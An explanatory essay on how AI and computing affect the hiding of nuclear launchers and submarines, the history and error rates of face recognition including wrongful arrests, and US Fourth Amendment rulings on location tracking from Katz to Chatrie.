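Time matters as much as coverage. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After three minutes, the area is about 28 square kilometres. Cutting the delay by a factor of ten cuts the area by a factor of a hundred, though roads and hills restrict where the truck can go. Radar satellites therefore need to pass over frequently. Passes every half hour would take about a hundred satellites, and that interval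 is still too long for a launcher on the move. Lalwani puts the flight time of most land-based missiles between the United States and Russia or China at just under 30 minutes, so the attacker might also have to keep tracking the launcher after firing.

Computers can examine images much faster than analysts can. At one metre per pixel, a picture of all of China would divide into about 190 million squares of ResNet-50's input size. An analyst who spent one second on each would need more than 6,600 eight-hour shifts. One GPU performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could run the network on all of them in about 25 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can study, so software could greatly shrink the area left to search or attack.

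Recognizing launchers is much harder than that speed suggests. If the network mistook one square in 100,000 for a launcher, each pass would yield 1,900 false targets. States can train their software on photographs from military parades, but those show clean vehicles at close range, so they are poor training data for finding a truck under a net in a radar image.

Lalwani describes several countermeasures from Thomas MacDonald's research. A defender can cover stretches of road with netting, build decoy trucks or, in wartime, attack satellites. Launchers can also wait in tunnels and move in short bursts. Moving at night or under cloud helps against cameras but not against radar. Driving faster is effective because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area the attacker has to cover.

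These measures do not make launchers as secure as they once were, since decoys and netting cost money and a satellite may catch a truck before it reaches cover. Lieber and Press make a strong case that launchers on land have become harder to hide, but that is still far from enough to give a leader the confidence to attack them all. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged their broader claim in *New Era or New Error?* (2018).

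### The dispute over transparent oceans

People have long predicted that submarines would become easy to detect. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes bouts of "transparent oceans anxiety" in the 1970s and 1980s, a fear that was hard to disprove because a breakthrough in detection could always be imminent.

The most pessimistic recent study is the Australian National University's *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues wrote after holding an expert workshop. They expect submarines to keep adopting new ways to avoid detection, but with less effect than during the Cold War. They estimate that by the 2050s these measures will reduce the chance of detection only from "very likely" to "likely". This is a judgement about the combined effect of technologies over 30 years, and nobody has yet demonstrated a sensor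 that could make detection likely.

Sanchez's MIT survey, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, makes order-of-magnitude estimates for each candidate technology for detecting missile submarines. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the limits that hold back detection today. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. The resulting article, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and only incrementally.

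Stefanick likewise finds no evidence that satellite radar could reliably search the open ocean for submarines. A submerged submarine disturbs the water, and radar can sometimes detect the traces at the surface, but they are much weaker when the submarine moves slower and deeper. Magnetic sensors can detect a steel hull, but only at close range. He expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least 20 years.

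Some forecasts go further. A commentary from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that networks of sensors and AI could make the oceans transparent by the 2030s. Asia Times describes Chinese articles claiming that an AI system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, caution that such a result would need many layers of connected sensors and a lot of data on the target's sound. They add that the reports do not show that China has built and tested such a network.

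The sceptics have the better case because they point to specific physical limits, while the optimists about detection mostly extrapolate from progress in computing. Bruce Jones and David Victor also conclude in *AI below the waterline* (Brookings, 2026) that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now. The 20-year forecasts are less certain for Chinese submarines than for American ones, which are quieter and have far more ocean to hide in.

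### AI and second-strike forces

Winter-Levy and Lalwani look beyond better sonar to an AI system that might combine sonar, magnetic readings, satellite radar, intercepted messages and reports from underwater drones to find a submarine that no single source would reveal. They think this would help but doubt it would be enough. Combining sources works only when each contributes some real information, and the defender can jam or deceive several at once.

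A state could also try to block retaliation without finding every weapon. It could build missile defences, but its enemy can add decoys more cheaply than it can add interceptors. It could also try to disable the enemy's command network. Winter-Levy sees cyberattacks as the most plausible way for AI to matter here, and the hardest to assess. But states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger it automatically.

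None of these attacks can be rehearsed in full. A state cannot practise destroying every enemy submarine, and testing malicious software on a real nuclear network might look like the start of a war. A president told that an AI had located all of China's weapons would have to trust a system that had never been used in a real attack.

Countermeasures take time, and Winter-Levy accepts that a sudden advance could leave rivals vulnerable until they adapt. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published by AI Frontiers, warns that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. The danger seems greater for mobile launchers than for submarines. Satellites that can photograph roads are already in orbit, so new software could quickly make them more useful. An ocean-wide sensor network would take years to build, and Stefanick points out that rivals would have warning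 and could prepare decoys and jamming.

A state that fears its weapons will be found may react long before anyone can find them. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear powers confident in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed. A government that believed, even wrongly, that its submarines or launchers were exposed would have more reason to automate its warning and launch systems.

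## Face recognition from the 1960s to today

Photographing a face is usually easy because most people don't try to hide, but identifying the person is harder. Researchers have used computers for this since 1963, so the task can be traced from the time of the CDC 6600 to the present.

### Bledsoe's 20 distances

Woodrow Bledsoe was a mathematician who had worked on programs that read printed and handwritten letters. In 1960 he helped found Panoramic Research, a company in Palo Alto, California, that worked mainly for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. The client for his face project was the King-Hurley Research Group, a front for the CIA. Bledsoe's *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (1963) began with a simplified problem, in which every photograph was sharp and showed the face from the same angle. By March 1964 he had moved on to photographs with different angles and lighting,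 and he concluded that recognising faces in a large sample of people was "beyond the state of the art".

Two of Bledsoe's illustrations, which *Portraits of Automated Facial Recognition* reproduces, show why a program that compared photographs point by point would have matched the wrong men. In one, he laid portraits of two different men over each other. The pose and lighting were the same, and the faces almost merged. In the other, he overlaid two portraits of one man, who had turned his head between them, and the result was a jumble of ears, eyes and hair.

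In 1964 and 1965 Bledsoe, Helen Chan and Charles Bisson got round this by dividing the work between a person and a computer. The University of Texas' *In Memoriam Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe* describes the method. An operator with an early graphics tablet marked points such as the pupils, the corners of the eyes and the peak of the hairline. The computer used their coordinates to calculate 20 distances, including the width of the mouth, then compared these with the distances stored for every known face and returned the closest records.

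Before comparing faces, the program had to correct for the angle of the head. If someone turns their head by 30 degrees, the distance between their eyes shrinks by 13% in the photograph, so the program had to divide the measured distance by 0.87. The nose and ears lie at different depths and shift by different amounts, so the correction also requires the head's three-dimensional shape. Bledsoe had only photographs of his subjects, so he used a standard head derived from measurements of seven real ones.

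According to *FRT in 'Bloom'* (Taylor, 2024), his collection consisted of 2,000 police mug shots. Operators could mark about 40 photographs an hour, so one person would have needed 50 hours to mark them all. *About Face* (2021), a survey of how researchers evaluate face recognition, attributes this rate to slow computers, but the computers had little arithmetic to do. Comparing two faces meant subtracting 20 pairs of distances, squaring the results and adding them up. That takes about 60 operations, so comparing one face with 2,000 others takes about 120,000. A CDC 6600 could have done this in a twenty-fifth of a second, and a computer a hundred times slower in four seconds.

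After Bledsoe left the company in 1966, Peter Hart continued the work at the Stanford Research Institute. In tests on more than 2,000 photographs, the computer consistently did better than people at the same task. The comparison slightly favoured the computer, because people had already found the eyes and mouths for it. The University of Texas' account does not name the computer or give the times. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Peter Hart* (2018), Hart calls it the world's first program to recognise human faces, and says that he could not publish it because of the agency that had paid for it.

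Digital pictures were also scarce. Hart's next project was the robot Shakey, whose camera produced images of 120 by 120 pixels in 16 shades of grey. His team had to build its own device to convert the camera's signal into numbers.

New York State recruited Bledsoe to help with a computer system for sharing criminal records. Taylor writes that the system never detected faces automatically, but that Bledsoe's work helped standardise mug shots for computer files.

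Other researchers also relied on a person to describe the face. In *Man-Machine Interaction in Human-Face Identification* (1972), Goldstein, Harmon and Lesk had people describe up to ten features of a photographed face, while a computer eliminated faces that did not match. In 99% of trials this narrowed 255 faces to fewer than 4%, or about ten people. In a national gallery of 12 million, 4% would be 480,000 people. Descriptions also lose a lot of information. In an experiment reported in *Scientific American* (1973), subjects recognised about 93% of the sketches an artist drew from photographs of their colleagues, but fewer than half of those drawn from descriptions.

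### Eigenfaces

To work without the operator, a program had to use the pixels directly. A portrait of 128 by 128 pixels is a list of 16,384 brightness values, but most of them carry little information about identity because all faces are broadly similar. In 1987 the mathematicians Lawrence Sirovich and Michael Kirby proposed storing only how a face differs from the average face.

Their method, principal component analysis, starts by averaging many portraits pixel by pixel and subtracting the average from each. It then finds the pattern of light and dark that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, then the pattern that accounts for most of what is left, and so on. On a screen these patterns look like blurred faces, hence the name eigenfaces. Any portrait is roughly the average plus a mixture of them:

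face ≈ average + w₁ × (eigenface 1) + w₂ × (eigenface 2) + …

The program finds each weight by subtracting the average face from the portrait, multiplying the result by one eigenface, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products. With 40 eigenfaces, 40 weights replace 16,384 pixels, and two photographs with similar weights probably show the same person.

Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland of MIT turned this into an automatic recognition system in 1991. They developed it with Arbitron, a ratings company that wanted a television set to record which members of a household were watching. The task was easier because there were only a few possible people, and they mostly sat still and faced the screen.

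Calculating 40 weights takes about 1.3 million operations, which a CDC 6600 could do in less than half a second. Finding the eigenfaces from 100 portraits would have taken it about two minutes of arithmetic, because the calculation can start from a 100-by-100 table of the similarities between portraits. The 6600 could therefore have used eigenfaces on still photographs in 1964 if anyone had thought of the method and had digital portraits. For video at 25 pictures a second, calculating the weights alone would have required 11 times the 6600's speed, and the program would also have had to find the face in each picture.

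Eigenfaces record whatever varies most between photographs, which is often the lighting or the angle of the head. This was a different form of the problem Bledsoe had faced. A later method, fisherfaces, uses patterns that differ more between people than between photographs of the same person. This helps when new photographs resemble those used to develop the method.

### Deep networks and templates

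Current systems use deep neural networks, which pass a picture through many layers of multiplication by stored numbers. Training adjusts those numbers using photographs labelled by person. Two pictures of the same person should give similar outputs, even if one is dark and the other shows the head turned, and pictures of different people should give different ones. The output is a template, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. Unlike Bledsoe's distances, these individual numbers need not correspond to nameable features such as the width of a mouth.

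A program compares two templates a and b by their cosine similarity. If every template has a length of 1, this is simply

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂

If templates had two numbers instead of 512, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0. The software reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

In 2014, DeepFace became the first deep-learning system to beat people at deciding whether two photographs show the same person, according to *About Face*. Hart's computer had beaten people at a related task in the 1960s, but only after an operator had marked every photograph.

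Picking the closest template is called the nearest-neighbour rule, which Hart had studied in his doctoral thesis before he worked on faces. He proved that, with enough examples, the rule makes less than twice as many errors as the best possible method. For two classes, its error rate approaches at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the best method's error rate, so if R is 5%, the limit is at most 9.5%. But police may have only one photograph of a person, and the theorem guarantees little about accuracy with so few examples.

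### Searching 12 million faces

Comparing two templates takes 512 multiplications and almost as many additions, or about 1,024 operations. A search of 12 million templates takes 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations. The CDC 6600 would have needed 68 minutes at three million operations a second, or seven hours at the better of its Linpack speeds. A GPU running at 10¹⁵ operations a second could do the arithmetic in 12 microseconds.

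The GPU cannot read the data that fast. At two bytes per number, the gallery takes up 12 gigabytes, and a GPU that reads three terabytes a second needs 4 milliseconds to read it once. The arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. Comparing 300 faces with each template as it arrives takes hardly any longer than comparing one, which cuts the time per search to about 14 microseconds.

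Reading the data would also have been the slowest step on the 6600. Stored at three tape characters per number, the gallery would have filled about 800 reels, and ten drives would have taken nearly five hours to read them.

Making the templates takes far more arithmetic than searching them. For a network the size of ResNet-50, at 8 billion operations per picture, the two machines compare as follows:

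| Task | CDC 6600 | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Make 12 million templates | about 1,000 years | 96 seconds |
| Read the gallery once | nearly 5 hours, from ten tape drives | 4 milliseconds |
| Do the arithmetic for one search | 68 minutes | 12 microseconds |

The GPU's times assume that it runs at full speed. A real system would take several times longer to make the templates, but an agency has to make them only once for each photograph. Searching does not require an expensive chip. ROC, a company that sells face recognition software, reports searching 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware. Approximate methods can save time by skipping most of the comparisons, but they may occasionally miss the closest face.

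### Computing, methods and photographs

A faster chip lets a given face recognition program produce the same template in less time, so the program's accuracy does not change. Faster chips reduce errors only indirectly, by making it practical to train larger networks on more photographs. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement in accuracy since the 1960s came from computing, how much from methods and how much from data.

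A lack of ideas and digital pictures delayed eigenfaces more than slow processors did. Deep networks needed much faster computers, since training one on a CDC 6600 would have taken thousands of years.

Training also needed varied photographs of the same people. *About Face* describes FERET, from 1996, as the first large collection of faces available to both researchers and companies. Labeled Faces in the Wild followed in 2007, with photographs from the web taken under uncontrolled conditions. Such photographs show the same person in different light, at different ages and from different angles, and point-by-point comparison had failed on this kind of variation. People had also often attached names to their photographs online, so many of the labels already existed. Marking a billion photographs by Bledsoe's method would have taken his operators 25 million hours.

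Online photographs also changed who could appear in a search. Bledsoe's gallery contained photographs taken by the police. Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of pictures from the web, so a search can now find someone who has never had contact with the police.

Growth in computing power probably explains most of the speed and scale of modern face recognition. Improvements in accuracy owe at least as much to new methods and online photographs. The eigenfaces method, for example, would still mistake a change of lighting for a change of person even on a modern GPU.

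### NIST's tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the best-known public tests. In a one-to-many test, the software searches a gallery for the person in a new photograph. NIST (2021) reports two error rates:

- The false negative identification rate is the share of searches that miss a person who is in the gallery.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are *not* in the gallery that still produce a match.

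Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, so each rate means little without the other.

The latest results, from August 2026, include searches of a gallery of 12 million people. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), one of the companies tested, says that it came first in every category of mug-shot search. In matching visa photographs with pictures taken at the border, its software made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry. That is a large gain for one year, but the percentage alone does not show how many people the software still missed, since the error rate could have fallen from 5% to 3% or from 0.5% to 0.3%.

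In July 2024, one of the best programs, from the Japanese company NEC, had a false negative rate of 0.15%, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). At that rate, the software misses 15 out of every 10,000 people who are in the gallery.

These low rates depend on good photographs. The main set in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) had 26.6 million pictures of 12.3 million people, mostly portraits taken under fairly controlled conditions. NIST's 2021 report describes problem images in official collections, including profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the intended subject. Dealing with these images reduced the miss rates of every program tested, although the programs themselves had not improved.

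Police often search with pictures much worse than mug shots. Taylor quotes the researcher Clare Garvie, who found that American agencies submit blurry stills from surveillance cameras, filtered pictures from social media and artists' sketches. There are no rules about which images they may use. A miss rate of 0.15% on mug shots doesn't show how well the software will work with a sketch.

An average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a threshold produces one false match per million comparisons for one group and ten per million for another. People in the second group are then ten times as likely to come up in a search for somebody else. Such gaps can arise when the training set has few photographs of a group, or has photographs of poorer quality for that group. Bledsoe's surviving pictures are all of white men, and his standard head would have suited some people better than others.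 IDEMIA says it is in the top tier for fairness in false positives, but that ranks it only against other companies, and a substantial gap could remain.

### Why large galleries produce false matches

Each search of a large gallery is millions of comparisons, and every one of them is a chance to make a mistake:

expected false matches = gallery size × false match rate

ROC reports its results on pairs of photographs at a false match rate of one in a million. The table applies that rate to searches in which the gallery contains the right person and the software finds them.

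| Gallery size | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 91% |
| 1 million | 1 | about 50% |
| 12 million | 12 | about 8% |

At this threshold, a match among Bledsoe's 2,000 photographs would almost certainly be correct, but a search of 12 million would return about a dozen wrong people for every right one. If the person sought is not in the gallery, every match is false.

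Raising the match threshold reduces false matches, but the software then misses more of the people it should find, especially in poor photographs. To get only one false match per hundred searches of 12 million people, the threshold must be high enough to cut the false match rate to about one in 1.2 billion comparisons. Suppose police run 1,000 searches at this threshold, the culprit is in the gallery in 100 of them, and the photographs are so bad that the software finds only half of those culprits. The searches produce 50 correct matches and about ten false ones. If officers arrested everyone who matched, about one arrest in six would be of the wrong person, even though only one search in a hundred produced a false match.

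False alarms make up a much larger share of matches when few of the people scanned are wanted, as happens every day on live camera networks. At the 2001 Super Bowl in Tampa, an experimental system compared faces in the crowd with mug shots held by local police, the state of Florida and the FBI. If ten people in a crowd of 70,000 were wanted, a system that raised one false alarm per hundred faces would produce about 700 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

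Police investigations often use no threshold. In what NIST calls investigation mode, the software returns a fixed number of the closest faces, however poor the resemblance, and a person decides which, if any, is a match. If the results show 50 different people, at least 49 of them are not the person police are looking for.

Human review is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The software has searched millions of people for those who look most like the culprit, so an innocent person at the top of the list may well be a close lookalike. An officer who compares the two photographs, or a witness who picks the same face from a line-up, is judging the same resemblance that produced the match. Independent evidence, such as a record of where the person was at the time of the crime, is much more useful.

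### Wrongful arrests

In July 2025 US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee. She spent six months in jail because of a face recognition mistake and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Fargo is more than a thousand kilometres from Tennessee. A search that covers the whole country can turn up a lookalike whom local police would never have considered.

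ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) describes another lawsuit, which accuses several agencies of arresting a Florida man because of a faulty match. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The true number is probably higher, because many people who accept a plea bargain or whose charges are dropped never sue. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without the total number of searches and arrests.

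In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a lawsuit over an arrest that followed a face recognition match. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque, and he sued the detective. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Meredith's ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

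The ruling does not forbid police from searching for a face, and it leaves open how much corroboration they need. At this stage, the judge denied the detective qualified immunity, which often protects officials from such lawsuits, but did not decide whether the detective is liable. According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy already treated a match only as a lead. Following it would have meant checking where Osorio had been before arresting him, which takes far longer than running the search.

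## Phone location records and the law of searches

A record of his movements might have spared Alain Vizcay Osorio an arrest in Kentucky. About 91% of Americans now own a smartphone, according to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), and many kinds of app log where the phone goes. Police can also start from the place and time of a crime and ask a company whose phones were there.

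The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge or magistrate may issue one only if there is probable cause (a fair probability of finding evidence) and the warrant describes what the police will search. These rules apply only if police conduct counts as a "search". Following someone down a public street does not, so officers may follow anyone without a warrant, but for most of American history they had the resources to follow very few people. The Supreme Court has had to decide whether the Fourth Amendment protects the privacy that this practical limit gave people.

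### Katz, Knotts and Kyllo

The Court's early cases tied searches to trespass. In 1928 it held that tapping a telephone line was not a search, because the police had not entered anyone's property. It abandoned this view in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had fixed a microphone to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded about 18 minutes of Charles Katz's calls. The Court held that this was a search even though nobody had entered the booth. Courts still use the test from Justice Harlan's concurring opinion, which protects a person who actually expects privacy if society is prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable.

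Harlan's test did not mention the cost of surveillance, which first became important in cases about tracking. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and arranged for a chemical company to sell it to a suspect. They followed the signal from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. Tokson (2020), in *The Emerging Principles of Fourth Amendment Privacy*, notes that the pursuit took several officers and a helicopter. The Court held that the tracking was not a search, since anyone could have seen the car carrying the drum on the road. The defendant warned that such a ruling would let police watch any citizen around the clock. The Court answered that "different constitutional principles" might apply if police ran such a dragnet. A year later, it held that monitoring a beeper inside a private house was a search.

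In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under heat lamps and pointed a thermal imager at his house from outside. The imager showed only which parts of the building were warm, but the Court called its use a search. It said that it had to preserve the "degree of privacy against government" that people had when the country adopted the Fourth Amendment. The amount of information made no difference, since an officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

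### Jones and the protection of high costs

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. Five relied on the physical act of attaching the device. The other four, in an opinion by Justice Alito, relied on the length of the tracking. Justice Sotomayor was one of the five but also agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so his view had five supporters too.

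Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, which only an unusually important case could justify. GPS had made such tracking cheap, so the law had to provide the protection that expense once provided. Sotomayor added that cheap tracking avoids two ordinary checks on police abuse, "limited police resources and community hostility".

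*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) draws on two legal theories that describe this reasoning. One is the law professor Orin Kerr's theory of equilibrium adjustment, which holds that courts tighten the rules when a new technology gives police more power and loosen them when it helps criminals. The courts aim to restore the balance that existed just before the change, which need not be the balance of 1791.

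In his theory of structural rights, Harry Surden argues that when an intrusion is too difficult or expensive to carry out, people are protected from it almost as if a law forbade it. A new technology can suddenly remove that protection without any vote or court ruling. Surden urges policymakers to replace the lost barrier with a legal one, such as the work of obtaining a warrant.

Neither theory specifies how far costs must fall before the law should respond. Alito gave no figures in his opinion, which the scholar Stephen Henderson called "an empirical opinion without any empirics".

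### The cost of an hour's tracking

Bankston and Soltani estimated the hourly cost of following someone. An average FBI agent cost $130,962 a year in pay and benefits for 2,600 hours of work, or about $50 an hour. A target can easily spot or lose a single agent on foot, so covert teams surround the target with about five people, one of whom can follow whichever way the target turns. A team of five costs $250 an hour on foot, or $275 with each agent in a separate car, including $5 an hour to run each car.

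Following a car with a beeper takes only two agents in one car, plus four hours of agents' time to install and remove the device. A GPS tracker takes the same four hours and costs $40 a month, but nobody has to follow the car. A phone company can track a phone without agents installing anything. The cost estimates for phone tracking use the fees that three companies charged police in 2009.

| Method | Per hour, one day | Per hour, one week | Per hour, 28 days | Total, 28 days |
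|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 | $50 | $33,600 |
| One car, two agents | $105 | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Beeper and one car | $113.33 | $106.19 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| Stingray and one car | $105 | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $1.43 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone company (AT&T) | $5.21 | $1.64 | $1.19 | $800 |
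| Phone company (T-Mobile) | $4.17 | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone company (Sprint) | $1.25 | $0.18 | $0.04 | $30 |

A stingray is a device that imitates a mobile phone mast to locate nearby phones.

Following a suspect with five cars for 28 days costs 2.6 times as much as using a beeper but 770 times as much as using a GPS tracker. Bankston and Soltani derive a rule of thumb from these figures that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. The rule fits the cases, since the Court allowed the beeper in *Knotts* and called the GPS tracking in *Jones* a search. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The Court in *Knotts* had also refused to treat efficient policing as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani answer that gains in efficiency are welcome, but a sudden large increase in police power needs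 a legal check.

Whether GPS tracking counts as a search under the tenfold rule depends on which older method the court compares it with. A beeper costs $200 plus $105 an hour, so it becomes ten times as expensive as a $240 GPS tracker after about 21 hours. Following someone with five cars becomes ten times as expensive in under nine hours. Twelve hours of GPS tracking would therefore be a search if compared with five cars, but not if compared with a beeper. Bankston and Soltani would use the previous generation of technology, which for GPS means beepers. But if four new techniques in a row each cut the cost to a third, tracking would become 81 times cheaper without triggering the rule.

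The estimates leave out the price of the equipment and the cost of reviewing the data. Agents who follow a suspect see what happens as they go, but someone has to read a GPS log afterwards. Ten hours of an agent's time would raise the cost of the 28-day log from $240 to $740, which is still 1/250 of the cost of using five cars, so the omission hardly matters for one suspect. Tracking a thousand people through Sprint would have cost $30,000 a month, and ten hours of reading for each would have added $500,000. Computing has reduced the cost of reviewing data more than the cost of any other step, so for large groups the true fall in cost is much greater once software does the reading.

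### The mosaic theory

Alito did not say when tracking becomes long enough to count as a search, only that 28 days was "surely" too long. His opinion and Sotomayor's both point towards the mosaic theory, under which many observations can together amount to a search even if none would alone. One trip to a clinic reveals little, but the same trip every Tuesday for two months, with a stop at a pharmacy on the way home, suggests an illness and a course of treatment.

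Kerr objects that the mosaic theory gives police no clear line. An officer has to know beforehand whether the next hour of tracking needs a warrant. A court has to decide which observations to add together, which Kerr calls the grouping problem. If one officer photographs a car on Monday and another follows it on Friday, it is unclear whether the two observations belong to the same mosaic.

*When Enough Is Enough*, by Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, replies that experiments can locate the line. A machine-learning program finds patterns in the records of people whose characteristics are known, then uses those patterns to predict the same characteristics for others. The paper argues that a mosaic exists once the data allow predictions above a chosen level of accuracy, and that collecting more data than that without a warrant would generally be an unreasonable search.

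In the Nokia Mobile Data Challenge, a 2012 competition, researchers worked with GPS and phone-mast records. They could estimate a person's gender, marital status, occupation and age from location history alone. They could also predict where someone would go next, and did better when they added the movements of that person's friends.

A study by Altshuler and colleagues (2012) measured how prediction accuracy changed as more phone data accumulated. Predictions of ethnicity barely improved for five weeks, then jumped, and jumped again after 28 weeks. Predictions of who someone's partner was improved sharply after five days. The argument for drawing a legal line at a certain amount of data depends on jumps like these, because a smooth curve would offer no natural place to draw it.

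The jumps come at different times, with one study offering three candidate lines at five days, five weeks and 28 weeks, and an officer cannot know in advance which fact the data will reveal. Bellovin and colleagues also suggest measures such as k-anonymity, in which k is the smallest number of people who share the same recorded details. For example, k is 50 if every trace in a collection fits at least 50 people, but drops to 1 if any trace fits only one person. Somebody still has to choose the acceptable k or accuracy, because an experiment cannot determine what is acceptable.

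Better software also shortens the permitted period of tracking. Bellovin and colleagues accept that courts should allow for foreseeable improvements, including future programs that analyse old data. If so, the period will keep shrinking, and a cautious court might as well protect location records from the first hour.

### Carpenter and seven days of records

Police suspected Timothy Carpenter of a string of robberies at Radio Shack shops. Without a warrant, they ordered two phone companies to hand over records of the masts his phone had connected to. One company produced 127 days of records, and the order to the other covered seven days. The records showed Carpenter's location an average of 101 times a day, each time within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

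In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the government relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people who voluntarily give information to a company lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The Supreme Court had applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979, but it declined by five votes to four to apply it to phone location records. The majority reasoned that these records revealed far more than a list of phone numbers and that people could not take part in modern life without creating them.

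The majority also noted that the government could search these records at "practically no expense", whereas a GPS tracker required police to choose a suspect and reach the car. Phone companies kept records on everyone, so police could pick a suspect years later and look up where that person had been. The majority wrote that such a suspect had "effectively been tailed every moment of every day". The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search but did not decide whether the same was true of shorter periods.

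Brazeal, in *Mass Seizure and Mass Search*, reads *Carpenter* as a response to the falling cost of digital surveillance. Even the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, could not afford to put a microphone in every home and listen to the recordings. Brazeal compares the ruling to *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which the Court began to regulate brief street stops as police made more of them. Police need less evidence for such a stop than for an arrest, and Brazeal proposes that digital searches likewise require a warrant only when they are the most intrusive, and reasonable suspicion otherwise. Investigators could then use minor records early in a case, when they rarely have enough evidence for a warrant.

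### Chatrie and two hours of records

On 20 May 2019 an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, but the robber had appeared to be talking on a phone, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google received its first such warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about how often these warrants work.

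Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, or 720 times a day, to within roughly 20 metres. The warrant set out three steps:

1. Google gave police an hour of nameless records for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union. There were 19.
2. Police chose nine of these and received two hours of records, including movements outside the circle.
3. Police chose three of the nine and received the users' names.

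One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential district right afterward.

On 29 June 2026 the Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining these records was a search. Justice Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would drop the *Katz* test and treat the records as Chatrie's property, a kind of electronic diary that Google was looking after. Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented, though Thomas joined Alito's dissent only in its argument that the Court should not have decided the case.

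The government argued that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that two hours can include a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the Court had never required a minimum amount of information. Eighteen minutes of recordings had been enough in *Katz*. A time limit would also be hard to apply. If six hours were allowed, it would be unclear whether an officer could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. Above all, police could choose whichever two hours suited them from a complete archive, so the short period did not limit their power.

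The government also called Location History optional, because only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly pressed people to turn it on and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. Almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something.

Alito thought this erased the limits the Court had promised in *Carpenter*. The data covered two hours, centred on a public place, and came from a service that users could decline. Bank records can reveal just as much about a person's politics or health, yet police still need no warrant for them, an inconsistency the majority did not resolve.

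Gorsuch asked why tracking someone digitally for two hours is a search when an officer could follow the same person for two hours without a warrant. One answer is the difference in cost. To learn the same facts by following people, police would have had to start before the robbery, with a team on each of the 19 phone users. At $250 an hour per team, that comes to $4,750 an hour for a single location. Since nobody knew where the robbery would happen, they would also have needed teams at every other possible location. Kagan made the same point without the prices, writing that Location History had in effect already monitored any place that later became interesting.

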